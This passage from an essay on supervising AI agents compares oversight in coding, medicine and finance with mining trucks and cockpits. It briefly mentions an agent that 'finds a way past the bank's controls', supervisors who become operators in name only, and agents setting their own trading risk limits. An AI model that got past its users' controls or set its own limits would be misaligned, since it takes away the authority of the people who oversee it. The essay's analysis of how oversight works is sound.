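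More autonomy doesn't always make an agent more useful, so competition might or might not draw customers to less restrained agents. A bank may prefer an agent that gives up on a payment to one that finds a way past the bank's controls. Mining companies accept trucks that stop when they can't determine their position, because a stopped truck costs less than a collision.

Microsoft's code covers how the model behaves, but the companies that use the model decide whether anyone watches it. A model that always obeys an order to stop preserves the supervisor's permission to intervene, but doesn't give the supervisor the time, information or skill to do so. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. A company could follow Microsoft's code fully and still have operators in name only, or no operators.

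### Coding, medicine and finance

Coding most resembles haulage in a mine, at least until the code is in use. One company controls the code, few outsiders have a say in who changes it, and an agent that gets stuck can simply stop. Automated tests detect some problems, as a truck's sensors do, but they catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for. So a few programmers might supervise many agents, as a few controllers supervise a fleet of trucks.

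The number of agents a programmer could supervise depends on how often the agents fail. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from companies' private code. The best agent, running Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, or about 31 out of 80. If each attempt took 45 minutes and each failure took a programmer an hour to sort out, one programmer could barely keep up with a single agent at that success rate. At 95%, one programmer could keep up with 15. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models have come out since, but the example shows that even a modest number of failures can quickly use up the savings in wages.

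The comparison with a mine no longer holds once the code handles real customers and money. Knight Capital's losses show how quickly a faulty release can do damage, so companies have good reason to keep a person in charge of releases even if agents write all the code. Planting known mistakes in the agents' work would test whether that person is a real safeguard, just as staged faults would test the observers in self-driving trucks.

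Medicine is closer to the airline cockpit. Doctors need licences, regulators require proof of safety before approving a drug or device, and the patients who bear the risk have little say in how a hospital staffs its wards. A doctor who checks an agent's work can also become an operator in name only, as nearly happened to the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions.

But safety should be easier to prove in medicine than in aviation, because many medical decisions are common and their results soon become clear. An airline would need millions of single-pilot flights to prove they were safe. If an agent made 3,000 routine decisions under a doctor's supervision without a serious error, we could be 95% confident that its serious error rate was below about one in 1,000. A large hospital group could collect that many cases in months. Agents will therefore probably be allowed to make common, low-risk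 decisions first, much as regulators let one pilot fly a small aircraft. Rare complications would still take far longer to study.

In finance, the best comparison depends on the work. Lending and insurance claims rarely require acting faster than competitors, and a customer whom an agent wrongly refuses may need a person to appeal to. Simpler programs already do most buying and selling, for which the trading floor is the obvious comparison. A model that takes four minutes to start answering can't react to news as fast as those programs do.

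Agents are more likely to take over the work that people still do before trading starts, such as research, writing the trading programs and choosing the risk limits. The limits matter most, because people exercise much of their remaining authority over fast trading by setting them. A firm that let an agent set its own limits would give up that authority too.
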